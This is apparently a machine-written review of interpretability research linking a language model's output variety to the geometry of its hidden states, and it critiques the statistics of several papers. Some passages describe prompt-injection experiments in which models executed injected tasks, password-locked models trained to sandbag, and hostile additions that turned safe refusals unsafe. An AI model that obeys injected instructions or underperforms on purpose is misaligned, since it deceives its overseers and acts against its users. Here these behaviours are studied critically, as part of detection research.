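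In the earlier example, three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and token entropy is 0.83 nats. If $h$ becomes three times as long, the logits become 6, 3 and 0. The top token's probability rises from 67% to 95%, and entropy falls to 0.21 nats. The direction of $h$ and the ranking of the tokens stay the same, so cosine drift is zero and greedy decoding still picks the same token.

Most current models rescale the last hidden state to a roughly standard length before computing the logits. They can still sharpen the output by shifting some of that length from directions that hardly affect the logits to directions that affect them more, and some neurons regulate confidence through this rescaling.

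The hidden state can also change a lot without changing the output. Suppose the state has four numbers and the logits copy the first three. If the state changes from (2, 1, 0, 3) to (2, 1, 0, −3), its length stays the same and its cosine drift is 1.29. The logits are still 2, 1 and 0, so the output does not change.

Real models come close to this second case. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in which a small change to a hidden state most affects the next-token probabilities. At almost every layer, changes in these directions affected the output by orders of magnitude more than changes of equal size outside them. Using a participation ratio, they estimated that there were far fewer sensitive directions than dimensions. Their theory applies to small changes around text that the model already predicts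 well, so it may not describe the large changes that a hostile prompt can cause.

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, found a weaker version of the same effect with ordinary sentences. They paired rewordings that kept a sentence's meaning with edits that changed it, choosing pairs that moved the hidden state by nearly the same distance. The edit that changed the meaning had at least twice the effect on the next-token probabilities in 5.8% of pairs for LLaMA, 12.6% for Qwen, 17.1% for Gemma and 24.1% for Mistral. These figures leave out pairs in which the rewording had the larger effect, so they may understate how often distance fails to predict the effect on the output.

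One solution is to weight each direction by its effect on the output. For a small change $\delta$, Picozzi uses

$$\text{change in output} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$ contains the weights, and the left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In 99 tests on 11 models, the median ratio of the measured change to the predicted one was 1.000. This weighted measure of internal change helps identify which changes affect the output, but it cannot provide independent evidence that internal structure and outputs change together, because it is defined by its effect on the output.

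A model can give the same answer from different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all possible weights, different prompts produce different last-token states. So when Cacioli's compressed Llama-3-8B answered "I" to nearly 2,000 different questions, its hidden states were probably all different, although the proof does not strictly cover the rounded numbers that a compressed model uses. The differences may have been tiny or unrelated to the correct answer, so the theorem does not show that the correct answer was still available to the model.

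Similar internal changes can also lead to different behaviour. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) took stored vectors that attention reads from a run with one persona and used them to replace some of those in a run with another. Replacing vectors in the early, middle or late layers produced similarly strong alignment with the new persona's vectors (0.91, 0.89 and 0.84). Only the middle-layer replacement transferred that persona's writing style and preserved a varied vocabulary.

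### Temperature and the path of hidden states in GPT-2

Temperature changes the next-token probabilities after the model has computed the current hidden state, so it cannot affect that state, but it can affect every later one because the sampled token becomes part of the input. If an experiment changes both the prompt and the temperature, researchers therefore cannot attribute a difference in the sequence of hidden states to the prompt alone.

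Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with GPT-2-medium, an older model. They recorded 128 numbers from four of its 24 layers at each step of a 256-token generation. From these they calculated an index with two equally weighted parts borrowed from neuroscience. One part measures whether fluctuations persist over many tokens, and is highest when the persistence is at a level typical of awake human brains. The other measures how much the synchrony between the 128 numbers varies over time.

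| Condition | Temperature | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 1.0 | 0.411 |
| Orders to repeat a word or phrase | 0.7 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts with noisier sampling | 2.5 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, some attention heads removed | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to some weights | 1.0 | 0.191 |

The index was lowest for repetition, but the lower temperature could have contributed. GPT-2 was also not trained to follow instructions, so some of the prompts to repeat a word may not have produced much repetition. Output entropy was not measured, so it is unclear how much the variety of the text differed between conditions.

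The statistics are also uncertain. Each condition had 15 generations, and the difference between reasoning and repetition was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a t-value, which compares a difference with its expected random variation, of 2.48, but its averages and standard errors imply about 7.9, so at least one of these figures appears to be wrong.

The index is also relative, because Ugail and Howard standardised both its parts across all 75 generations. A score of −0.575 therefore has no fixed meaning outside this set of conditions. They recommend repeating the experiment with prompts that produce equal output entropy. Using the same temperature for both kinds of prompt would be a simpler first step, and recording token entropy at each step would show whether the index provides any information that token entropy doesn't.

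## When do outputs and internal structure change together?

Many prompts change both a model's behaviour and its hidden states, but most experiments measured some property of the outputs other than variety. These experiments therefore do not show that a loss of output variety accompanies a loss of internal structure.

| Context | Measured in the outputs | Measured inside the model |
|---|---|---|
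| Ordinary text that starts to loop | Token entropy and repetition | Dimension of the path of internal states |
| Documents with injected instructions | Whether the model executed, refused or ignored them | Shape and spread of clouds of hidden states |
| Questions with and without a hostile addition | Whether a right answer or a refusal changed | Probe scores and attention vectors |
| Long conversations | Whether the model broke an instruction | Clustering of hidden states |
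| Bans on a word or punctuation mark | Length and content of the reply | Probes for reply length |
| Snippets that build up over 15 rounds | Error rate | Drift of hidden states and attention |
| Passages that contradict what the model learned | No measure of variety | Concentration of the last hidden state |

### Text that falls into a loop

A model's output variety and the dimension of its internal path fall together when it starts to repeat itself. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) compares token entropy, distinct-2 and the path's correlation dimension in the same generations, without hostile or contradictory prompts. The correlation dimension fell steadily as the text got longer, and more steeply at low temperatures, where the collapse into loops was also stronger. In one example, token entropy fluctuated well before the loop began, and distinct-2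 dropped only once the repetition was obvious.

Another test held token entropy constant by adjusting the temperature at every step. Models still fell into loops if the constant was below a critical value, so the text and the internal path both lost variety while token entropy stayed the same. This is possible because a model with low token entropy usually picks the most likely token, which can be the one that continues a loop. If that token has a probability of 99% at each step and one other token has 1%, token entropy is 0.056 nats, and the model would repeat a ten-token phrase exactly about 90% of the time.

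Part of this agreement is automatic because a model computes its hidden states from the text, so repeating text produces nearly repeating states, whatever started the repetition. A fall in the dimension of the hidden states before any visible repetition would be better evidence that the narrowing began inside the model. The steady decline in average dimension hints at this, but an average can also fall steadily if individual runs collapse suddenly at different times.

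### Injected instructions and the shape of hidden states

Fay and colleagues used persistent homology to study six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They used more than 62,000 prompts, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned prompts, the document contained an injected second task.

With poisoned prompts, the points in the cloud lay farther from their neighbours. The cloud also had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, samples of clean prompts had on average about 155 more loops than samples of poisoned prompts. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the cloud spread out as its shape became simpler.

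The greater distance between neighbours appeared in all six models, but the other parts of the pattern had exceptions. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, poisoned prompts produced about 136 more loops than clean ones. In Mixtral's last layer, the loops from poisoned prompts no longer outlasted those from clean ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others.

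The pattern may come from how the poisoned prompts were built rather than from their hostility. Each one has an extra task, and these tasks came from several collections of harmful requests. A more mixed set of prompts would probably give a more spread-out cloud even if every request were harmless. Injecting harmless second tasks would test this.

Fay and colleagues dropped the summary numbers that largely duplicated others, leaving four to nine of the 41, depending on the layer. A classifier given only these numbers separated clean samples from poisoned ones perfectly at all five layers tested in Mistral. At layer 1, two standard classifiers given the hidden states directly were only 87% to 89% accurate, although another reached 99.5%. The comparison is unfair because each summary described 4,096 prompts, while the standard classifiers classified one prompt at a time. If clean and poisoned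 prompts differed by a tenth of a standard deviation on some measure, a classifier given one prompt would be right about 52% of the time. The average of 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a classifier given the average would be right 99.9% of the time.

The training and test samples must also have shared many prompts, because Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 prompts for each condition, or about 262,000 draws from a much smaller set. Overlap does not explain all of the accuracy, since the classifier was still perfect in later layers with 30 samples of only 100 prompts each. So the difference between the clouds is real, but the perfect score does not mean that the method could identify an individual poisoned prompt.

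Fay and colleagues connected internal structure to behaviour in a separate analysis, which divided the poisoned prompts by whether the model executed, refused or ignored the injected task. They represented each prompt by the change in its hidden state, found its 30 nearest neighbours, and calculated how much of the local variance lay outside the main direction:

$$\text{dispersion ratio} = \frac{\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \dots}{\lambda_1}$$

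Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.5. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than for clean prompts both when the model executed the injected instruction and when it ignored it, so the ratio does not track obedience. When the model refused, the ratio in these layers was lower than for clean prompts.

Refusal is the most promising case for a link between hidden states and behavioural entropy. Models often word their refusals similarly, so less varied outputs may have accompanied less dispersed hidden states, but Fay and colleagues did not measure how varied the refusals were. They also chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, which probably exaggerates the effect.

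The pattern was less consistent in models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, loops generally formed at larger distances in Llama-3-8B, as they did with injected instructions, but at smaller distances in Mistral's later layers. The near-total collapse of answer letters that Cacioli found was also in Llama-3-8B, but Cacioli used different instructions and recorded no hidden states, so the two results cannot be combined.

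Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, also report topological compression, but with almost the opposite pattern. They studied small models such as BERT and DistilGPT2, treated the tokens of one prompt as points, and calculated the distances between them from attention weights. When they added a prefix meant to make the model underperform, loops appeared at smaller distances and disappeared sooner, and the maximum number of loops present at once was higher.

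The prefix also lengthened the prompt, which adds points and spreads attention over more tokens, so length alone might explain the change. Most of the models were built to analyse text rather than generate it, and the example outputs are labelled as illustrative. The shared name is not evidence that Fay and colleagues' result replicates.

### Hostile prompts that change the answer

*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states in matched pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a hostile addition, such as a false premise, a wrong calculation or an instruction not to check the answer. A pair "flipped" if a correct answer became wrong or unsupported, or if a safe refusal became at least partly unsafe.

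The CauTrace method uses seven probes meant to detect stages of reasoning, such as recalling facts, calculating, committing to an answer and checking it. The table gives the largest difference in probe-based measures between flipped and unflipped pairs, in standard deviations. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task and model | Pairs | Clean successes | Flips | Largest difference |
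|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 500 | 119 | 31 | −3.18 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B | 500 | 90 | 9 | +2.98 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 133 | 24 | −3.13 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 220 | 67 | +0.23 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-3B | 300 | 208 | 44 | +0.64 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 258 | 38 | +0.64 |

If the values followed a bell curve, a difference of three standard deviations would make the average flipped pair more extreme than 99.9% of the unflipped ones. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the calculation probe showed the largest differences on reasoning. In the 3B model, the rule-following probe became active later.

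Each figure is the strongest of several measures, and selecting the strongest favours large values. The 1.5B model's safety result of 0.23 is no evidence of a link, because the largest of just ten unrelated measures would typically reach about 0.26 by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the reasoning results, because even with only nine flips, the largest of 100 unrelated measures would typically be about 0.9.

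A more serious problem is that Ding and colleagues trained the probes on labels derived from the type of task, the position in the text and whether the final output was correct, rather than on stages of reasoning labelled by hand. A flip on a reasoning task is a change from a correct output to a faulty one. The readings of a probe trained partly on correctness should therefore change more when a pair flips, even if the probe detects no stage of reasoning.

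The choice of comparison group could account for some of the effect. In the 1.5B model, about 380 of the 469 unflipped reasoning pairs could not have flipped because the model's answer was already wrong. Comparing the 31 flips with the 88 pairs that stayed correct would be fairer.

The probes also failed a test of whether they measured what they were named for. Each hostile addition to a reasoning task targeted one of the seven stages. The targeted stage changed most in 15% to 17% of pairs, hardly more than the 14% expected by chance.

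Internal changes were much more common than flips. In the 3B model, hostile additions to reasoning questions slightly lowered, on average, the stable rank of the query vectors, which attention uses to find relevant tokens. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions a set of vectors spans. It fell in about five out of six pairs, if the changes followed a bell curve. Only 9 of the 500 pairs flipped.

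Ding and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so their results cannot show how much the answers to a single prompt vary. Flips also cannot show whether answers became less varied across questions, because wrong answers can vary as much as right ones.

### Long conversations that break an instruction

In an exploratory experiment, a student followed Llama-3.1-70B through 26 long conversations and recorded its hidden states every five turns. In 14 conversations, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 tested safety instructions. The model broke its instruction in 21 conversations, usually suddenly and most often around turn 10.

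Hidden states formed tighter groups in conversations where the model broke the instruction, with a silhouette score of 0.61, compared with 0.21 in conversations where it complied. This score is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap. The student described compliance as "high-entropy", but the term refers to the arrangement of hidden states. The experiment tested whether the model obeyed and did not measure how varied its replies were.

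Only five conversations kept to the instruction, and all five were about contractions. The 21 that broke it formed groups of 16, 4 and 1, so the apparent structure depends on very few cases. Predictions based on two layers were correct for 12 of the 14 conversations about contractions (85.7%). Always predicting failure would have been correct for nine of the 14, and choosing the best two of 80 layers makes a high score by chance likely.

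### Banned commas and shorter replies

A harmless restriction can make a model's reply much shorter, and a probe can predict the shorter length before the model writes anything. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added instructions such as "do not use commas" to 40 requests for explanations, advice or analysis. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's reply shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

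Across seven instruction-tuned models, judges rated the restricted replies 14% to 48% less comprehensive than the originals. The base versions of three of these models showed only small, inconsistent effects. The restricted replies were shorter and also omitted information. In a sample of 192 pairs, they contained only 49.8% of the factual claims in the originals.

The models could usually write longer replies that obeyed the ban. When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, Llama's replies kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. The corresponding figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a shorter reply as soon as they read the restriction.

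To look for this plan, the researchers trained probes to predict reply length from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They used three versions of each request: one without a ban, one that banned commas and one that banned the word "the". On prompts held out from training, the probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length. Across five models, the probes worked better where more content was lost (correlation 0.92). In base models, the probes did worse than always guessing the average length.

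However, a probe could predict length well by detecting only which version of the request the model had received. Under the two bans, Qwen's replies kept 9% and 16% of their usual length, while Mistral's kept 46% and 57%. If lengths otherwise vary by about 25% around the average for each version, the version alone would explain about 89% of the variation in length for Qwen and 63% for Mistral. The published probes explain 93% and 51%.

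This would also explain the correlation with severity, because the more a ban shortens replies, the better its presence predicts their length. It would explain the failure in base models too, since the bans had little consistent effect there. A better test would be to check whether the probe can predict which replies will be longer among requests with the same ban.

Even if the model plans the length in advance, a readable plan is not a loss of internal structure. Replies can also lose content without losing variety, because 40 short replies can differ from one another as much as 40 long ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated three replies to each prompt, so their data could be used to test whether bans also make replies more alike.

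### A drift measure that was already at its ceiling

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadows in the Attention* that errors and internal drift grow together as unhelpful context is added to a prompt. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added one snippet of context in each of 15 rounds. One series of snippets was relevant but contained subtle errors. The other was irrelevant, and the paper describes it as misleading in one place and factual in another.

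Their central claim concerns "attention-locking", a point after which errors supposedly become hard to correct. They identify it partly from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's attention with and without the added context, which levels off at about 0.69. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, the divergence is

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

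If $P$ and $Q$ do not overlap, $M$ is half of $P$ wherever $P$ is positive and half of $Q$ wherever $Q$ is positive. Each term in the sum is then half of $\ln 2$, so the maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Wei and colleagues give the maximum as 1, which is correct only for base-2 logarithms. Their values are in nats, so they had almost reached the maximum in the first round. Assuming a maximum of 1 makes 0.69 look like a level where the values settled naturally.

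The table shows the two Qwen2.5 models with relevant snippets. Rank correlation measures how similarly a model ranks the positions in the prompt by weight with and without the snippets.

| Round | Divergence, 7B | Divergence, 1.5B | Rank correlation, 7B | Rank correlation, 1.5B | Cosine drift, 7B | Cosine drift, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6748 | 0.6745 | −0.0934 | −0.0934 | 0.158 | 0.155 |
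| 7 | 0.6897 | 0.6896 | −0.0167 | −0.0167 | 0.237 | 0.104 |
| 15 | 0.6913 | 0.6913 | −0.0078 | −0.0078 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Prompt length probably explains the high divergence. Wei and colleagues padded the shorter attention distribution with near-zero values before comparing it with the longer one. For a model that attends equally to every token, lengthening the prompt from 20 tokens to 400 would give a divergence of 0.59, and lengthening it to 2,000 would give 0.67, with no change in how the model attends. The identical rank correlations also suggest this. Models of different sizes should not rank positions identically, but models from one family usually split text into the same tokens, so their prompts have the same length.

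Cosine drift does not have this problem, and it did not rise consistently. In the 1.5B model with irrelevant snippets, it fell from 0.139 to 0.067 while the reported error rate rose from 90% to 100%.

The error rates are also doubtful. With relevant snippets, they were already between 78% and 90% in the first round, which left little room for them to rise. An answer counted as an error if any one of three tests flagged it, and one test flagged any answer containing a name or number that was not in the reference answers, so a correct answer with an extra detail could count as wrong. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that Wei and colleagues scored about 50 answers per condition rather than one for each of the 817 questions. If so, a rise from 90% to 94% is a difference of two answers.

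From round 7 onwards, all six models scored 0.8228 for similarity to the reference answer with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also matched each other on every published output measure in rounds 7 and 15. Different models would not get the same scores if the scores measured their answers.

One possible explanation is that the scored text included the prompt. Another measure, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, fell almost exactly as it would if the scored text grew by the same amount each round. For Qwen2.5-7B with relevant snippets, the formula $0.25/(t+1.4)$, where $t$ is the round, reproduces all seven published values to within 3%. Common versions of the similarity score cut off long texts, so if the prompt was included, every model would have received the same score for the same prompt once the snippets filled the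 available space.

Wei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.66 between attention-locking and how correctable errors were, but they describe no attempt to correct the models. Their results therefore do not establish that internal drift and errors rise together.

### Conflicting facts and sparser hidden states

Contradictory context does appear to change the last hidden state. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that this state becomes sparser when a passage contradicts what the model learned. A sparse state has most of its energy, the sum of its squared numbers, in a few positions. Their main measure is the share of energy in the largest $k$% of positions:

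$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th number in the state and $T_k$ is the set of positions with the largest absolute values. If a state has ten numbers, one of them 3 and the rest 1, the top 10% holds half the energy. Doubling every number would leave this share unchanged.

Jin and colleagues paired questions with either a truthful passage or a false one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of energy in the top 5% of positions was about 0.06 higher with the false passage than with the truthful one. Three other measures also indicated a more concentrated state. All four differences were far too consistent to be due to chance.

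Hidden states also became sparser with harder maths problems, longer contexts and more answer options. The pattern was clear in averages over many questions but noisy for individual ones, and it appeared mainly in the last layer. Because context length affects sparsity, a hostile prompt and its control need to be equally long here too.

To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial set of facts. Its internal states first became sparser, then denser again as it learned the material. They argue that familiar inputs produce dense states because training has had time to develop them, while the states for unfamiliar inputs remain sparse. If they are right, sparsity indicates that an input is unfamiliar rather than adversarial.

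A sparse hidden state can still produce a varied output, even though the last state directly determines the next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a model has only two possible tokens, and the score of each equals the first number in the state. The state (2, 0) has only one nonzero number, but it gives each token a probability of 50%.

Sparser states may even accompany more varied answers. Jin and colleagues made some questions harder by increasing the number of options from 10 to 15 or 20, which would normally make a model less certain. Han and colleagues found that, on average, a false document left models less certain of yes-or-no answers than a correct one. If both effects occur in the same model, contradictory context makes its last hidden state more concentrated while making its answers more varied. Measuring sparsity and answer entropy on the same prompts would test this directly.

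## When do outputs fail while the information inside survives?

A model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states still contain information that would support a better one. Most experiments on this measured accuracy, refusals or ratings rather than output diversity, but they are relevant to behavioural entropy collapse because they show that an output failure need not start with a loss of information. Cacioli found a hint of this from outputs alone, since answers could concentrate on a few letters while accuracy still depended on the question.

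### False examples and late layers

The best-known early case is *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which gave 11 older models up to 40 labelled examples before each question, on tasks such as judging the sentiment or topic of a text. In the false version, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way. For instance, every article about sport might be labelled as business.

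Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to track the answer across the model's layers. The logit lens converts the hidden state at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, using the model's own final step. It needs no training, so it cannot learn the task itself the way a probe might.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy then rose with true examples and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model.

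Halawi and colleagues switched off parts of the late layers to find the cause. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Model | Examples | Full model | Late attention off | Late feed-forward off | Late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
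| GPT-J | True | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT2-XL | True | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | True | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, late attention layers caused most of the accuracy loss from false examples. Some heads in these layers attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and copied them. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9% on average.

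False examples lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, and switching off the late layers restored only about 10. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, it restored less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, so its answers still varied with the question. The model was arguably following the prompt, because a consistent relabelling is a pattern that it can learn.

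Newer work confirms that models can give a wrong answer even when the right one is available internally, but finds the right answer closer to the output. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers, the correct concept already had substantial probability when the model committed to an answer. This share rose with model size.

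An output can be wrong even though the model favors the right answer overall, if that answer's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose three ways of starting the right answer have probabilities of 20% each, and a single wrong answer has 40%. The right answer has 60% in total, but greedy decoding picks the wrong one. The right answer can be found from the next-token probabilities, without a probe.

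### Contradictions in stories

Hidden states can also reveal a contradiction that doesn't show up in a model's answers. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one version and never worries about her diet in the other. Both versions then contain the same sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger.

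They trained probes to distinguish the two versions of each story using the hidden state at the end of that sentence, and again using the state at the end of the story. Both versions of a story were always in the same set, either training or test. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The table shows how accurately each method separated coherent stories from incoherent ones.

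| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the story's end | Model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Qwen2.5 7B rated coherent stories 6.63 on average and incoherent ones 6.61. A loss of variety across questions would produce averages this close, but so could individual ratings that varied widely.

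The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled data and applied at exactly the right point in the story. At the end of the story, where the model has to give its rating, the gap between the probe and the ratings was much smaller, and two models' ratings beat the probe. The information could still remain in the hidden states of the earlier sentence, where attention can reach it.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. De Langis and colleagues wrote a third version of the stories that explains the apparent contradiction. For example, a friend had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. Probes separated these stories from incoherent ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 80% to 92% when separating coherent stories from incoherent ones. The paper suggests the probes may detect surprising events rather than contradictions.

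If the cheeseburger were still surprising in the explained version, a probe should easily separate that version from the ordinary coherent one, but its accuracy was only 43% to 54%, about chance. With so few stories, the results do not clearly support either interpretation.

### Signs of uncertainty that do not stop an answer

Models often answer questions that have no answer, even when their hidden states distinguish those questions from ordinary ones. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) attributes this to a weak connection between the internal signal and the output. The study compared easy factual questions with impossible ones and with a "hallucination" set that models answered correctly only 20% to 30% of the time.

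Hidden states for the difficult questions spread over more directions locally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated dimension was 11.8 for easy questions, 15.1 for the hallucination set and 18.1 for impossible questions. The paper describes the increase as two- to threefold, but its table for three language models shows increases by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

This difference sometimes appeared in the outputs. Average confidence fell by half in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.047 on easy questions to 0.024 on the hallucination set, but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B, where it went from 0.251 to 0.244. So the claim that uncertainty fails to affect the output fits Qwen better than Llama.

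For their repair experiment, Ruscio and Thompson trained a classifier to separate easy questions from difficult ones using a middle-layer hidden state $h$. They then used its estimate to raise the score of a word such as "unsure":

$$z'_{\text{unsure}} = z_{\text{unsure}} + \gamma\,P(\text{uncertain} \mid h)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. On the hallucination set, refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B. A different repair, which moved the hidden states of difficult questions towards the region that easy ones occupy, did not help. The share of replies that fell into loops rose from 9.9% to 12.9% in Llama and stayed at 1.8% in Qwen.

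The near-perfect refusal rate is less impressive than it looks. If $\gamma$ were 20, a classifier estimate of only 50% would add 10 to the score of "unsure" and multiply its odds by about 22,000. Raising that score for every question would also produce 100% refusals, so a fair test must include the refusal rate on easy questions. The easy questions were written with AI help and the hallucination set came from two existing tests, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise each question's source.

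Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same failure in ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared two scores just before the model began its reply:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The first and second are the scores of the most likely tokens to begin an answer and an admission such as "I don't know", respectively. A positive $\Delta$ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

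On average, $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. So in these models, information about whether a question had an answer reached the output scores, but often too weakly to prevent a reply.

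Nguyen and colleagues also broke $\Delta$ down into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The parts that favoured answering tended to act earlier than those that favoured abstaining. In GPT-J, by contrast, late layers made answers worse. Late layers can apparently either correct or introduce mistakes, depending on the prompt.

Making the abstaining parts up to three times stronger cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it mostly made the models abstain more often overall. A small network that read the contributions of the selected parts separately made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The same kind of network was right on only 69.4% of questions when it read an equal number of randomly chosen parts.

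Some of the gain in accuracy could come from tuning the network's decision threshold, since the models' own decisions had no such tuning. But AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, rose by 8.2 percentage points. The separate contributions therefore contain information that is lost when the model adds them up.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Vera compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in three models on 200 questions from each of three tests. A third prompt asked for long, irrelevant text, to check whether length alone mattered. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 47.3%, but all three models did worse with it on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test.

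Before each reply, a probe used the model's hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe had a high AUROC on ARC-Challenge even though reasoning sharply reduced accuracy. Vera takes this as a sign that useful internal information did not always lead to the right answer.

This result is weaker evidence than decoding the correct answer from the hidden states would be, because the probe only predicts whether the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 20 easy questions right and 80 hard ones wrong. A probe that recognises difficulty could have a perfect AUROC of 1, even if the hidden states contain no trace of the right answers to the 80 hard questions. Vera also counted replies without a readable option letter as wrong, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from formatting.

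Each probe was also tested on only about 40 questions. If half the answers were right, a useless probe would get an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time. When Vera shuffled the training labels, AUROC fell to near chance, which makes a fault in the procedure less likely. But several probes did much better on their training data than on new questions.

Prompting with step-by-step instructions lowered first-token entropy in Mistral-7B but raised it in LLaMA-3.1-8B. As with Vera's other entropy figures, this difference may reflect only how the models begin a reply.

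### A tool that never works

An internal reading can also change without the behaviour that normally accompanies it. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. They defined "functional collapse" as at least five attempts and entropy at least 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline. This rise in entropy distinguishes it from behavioural entropy collapse, despite the similar name.

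When the model reached that point, the program inserted a message. Technical messages suggested a possible cause and another approach. Reassuring messages told the model that it was not at fault and could stop. Each type had an impersonal and a first-person version, and one condition scrambled the words of the first-person reassurance. Santana and Vico also trained probes for eight emotions on 10,000 short stories and applied them to the model's hidden states after the message.

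| Message | Tasks abandoned | Average attempts | Attention to message | "Resigned" reading | "Hopeful" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33.2 | – | – | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 33.4 | 0.250 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 32.7 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 14% | 31.0 | 0.466 | 1.24 | 0.54 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | 26.7 | 0.427 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
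| Scrambled reassurance | 8% | 33.3 | 0.548 | 0.49 | 1.19 |

The two reassuring messages had similar effects on seven of the eight probes, but only the first-person version clearly changed behaviour. Attention did not predict behaviour either, since the scrambled message received the most attention but did not change how often the model gave up.

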